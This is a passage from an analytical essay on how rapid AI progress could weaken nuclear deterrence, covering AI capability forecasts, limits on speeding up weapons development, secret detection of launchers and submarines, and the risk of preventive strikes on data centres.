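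If they are right, windows of vulnerability could open sooner than defence ministries expect. Amodei hopes a slowdown might provide "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Designing a submarine takes much longer. But he runs a company that sells AI, and outsiders cannot easily check what he sees inside it. His essay is also concerned with loss of control and misuse of AI, not submarine detection.

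Pimpale reports a more measurable trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that in 2026 models could complete about 80 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour, and the length of tasks they can complete at that rate has been growing exponentially. Reaching three working days, or 24 hours, would take between four and five doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen in 2030 or 2031, as Pimpale expects, and at one every six months, around the end of 2028. The tests mostly involve software, and a model that can program for three days without help may still be poor at designing an underwater sensor.

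Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how AI affects the pace of scientific discovery in general, and no sound way to project it. They contrast Microsoft's goal of making 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science in 25 years with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might slow science down. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that AI could make predictions from wrong theories good enough that researchers keep the theories.

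Faster research also speeds up only part of the process of building a weapon. If a satellite network takes two years to design and three to build and launch, AI that does the design work in three months reduces the total from five years to three and a quarter. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow steps limit the gain from speeding up the others. Pimpale accepts that it applies here, since even infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments. Analysing old data or breaking into a network involves no factories and few experiments, so a fast takeoff could matter soonest in these areas.

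### Where the accounts meet

Winter-Levy warned that a rival might not notice if better AI found launchers or submarines in data that an intelligence agency already holds. Pruet and colleagues have a similar worry about scientific discoveries, which could be nearly impossible to detect from outside if they were made inside a data centre. Their example is the AI-assisted search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

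This secrecy would greatly help a country planning a disarming strike, because the rival would keep relying on habits that no longer protected it. The rival would also stay calm for as long as the secret held, but a conventional war would reveal the secret and end that calm. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States could find five launchers a day, and then lost 20 on the first day, they would have to reconsider how safe their whole force was. Having only just learned of the new software, they could not tell whether it worked only on DF-26s or also on the long-range missiles.

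American writing about AI could make Chinese officials more likely to guess wrong. An official who had read Aschenbrenner would have reason to suspect that the losses were the beginning of a disarming attack, even if American commanders only wanted to protect their ships. Lalwani recommends that governments be careful about saying they must be first to a "wonder weapon", because such talk can encourage dangerous nuclear competition. Pimpale expects major powers to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning if they believe that AI will weaken their deterrents, whether or not anyone builds the systems he describes.

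Entanglement also makes the middle level in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme look unstable. They call this level subnuclear dominance and define it as an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence undisturbed. One of their examples is a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure. But early-warning centres and command posts use electricity and telephone lines too. Although backup generators would keep many of them running for a while, leaders who had just lost their country's power grid would have good reason to ask whether their nuclear forces were next. A state that sought only subnuclear dominance could therefore frighten its rival as much as if it had sought to overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent.

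Fear of a future disarming strike might even start a war. Pruet and colleagues compare a world where the benefits of AI arrive gradually with one where they arrive abruptly. Suppose the government that is behind counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100 and a war over data centres as a loss of 40. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that waiting ends in domination, its expected loss from waiting is 10, so it should wait. If it sees a 50 per cent chance, the expected loss is 50, and attacking looks better. Preventive attacks have been considered before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

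A strike on a data centre could cause the kind of incidental damage that Acton describes. The computers that train a new model might also process satellite images for the armed forces. A rival that bombed them to slow an AI project would then also weaken the other side's ability to watch for a nuclear attack. Officials there would have to decide within hours what the bombing was for.
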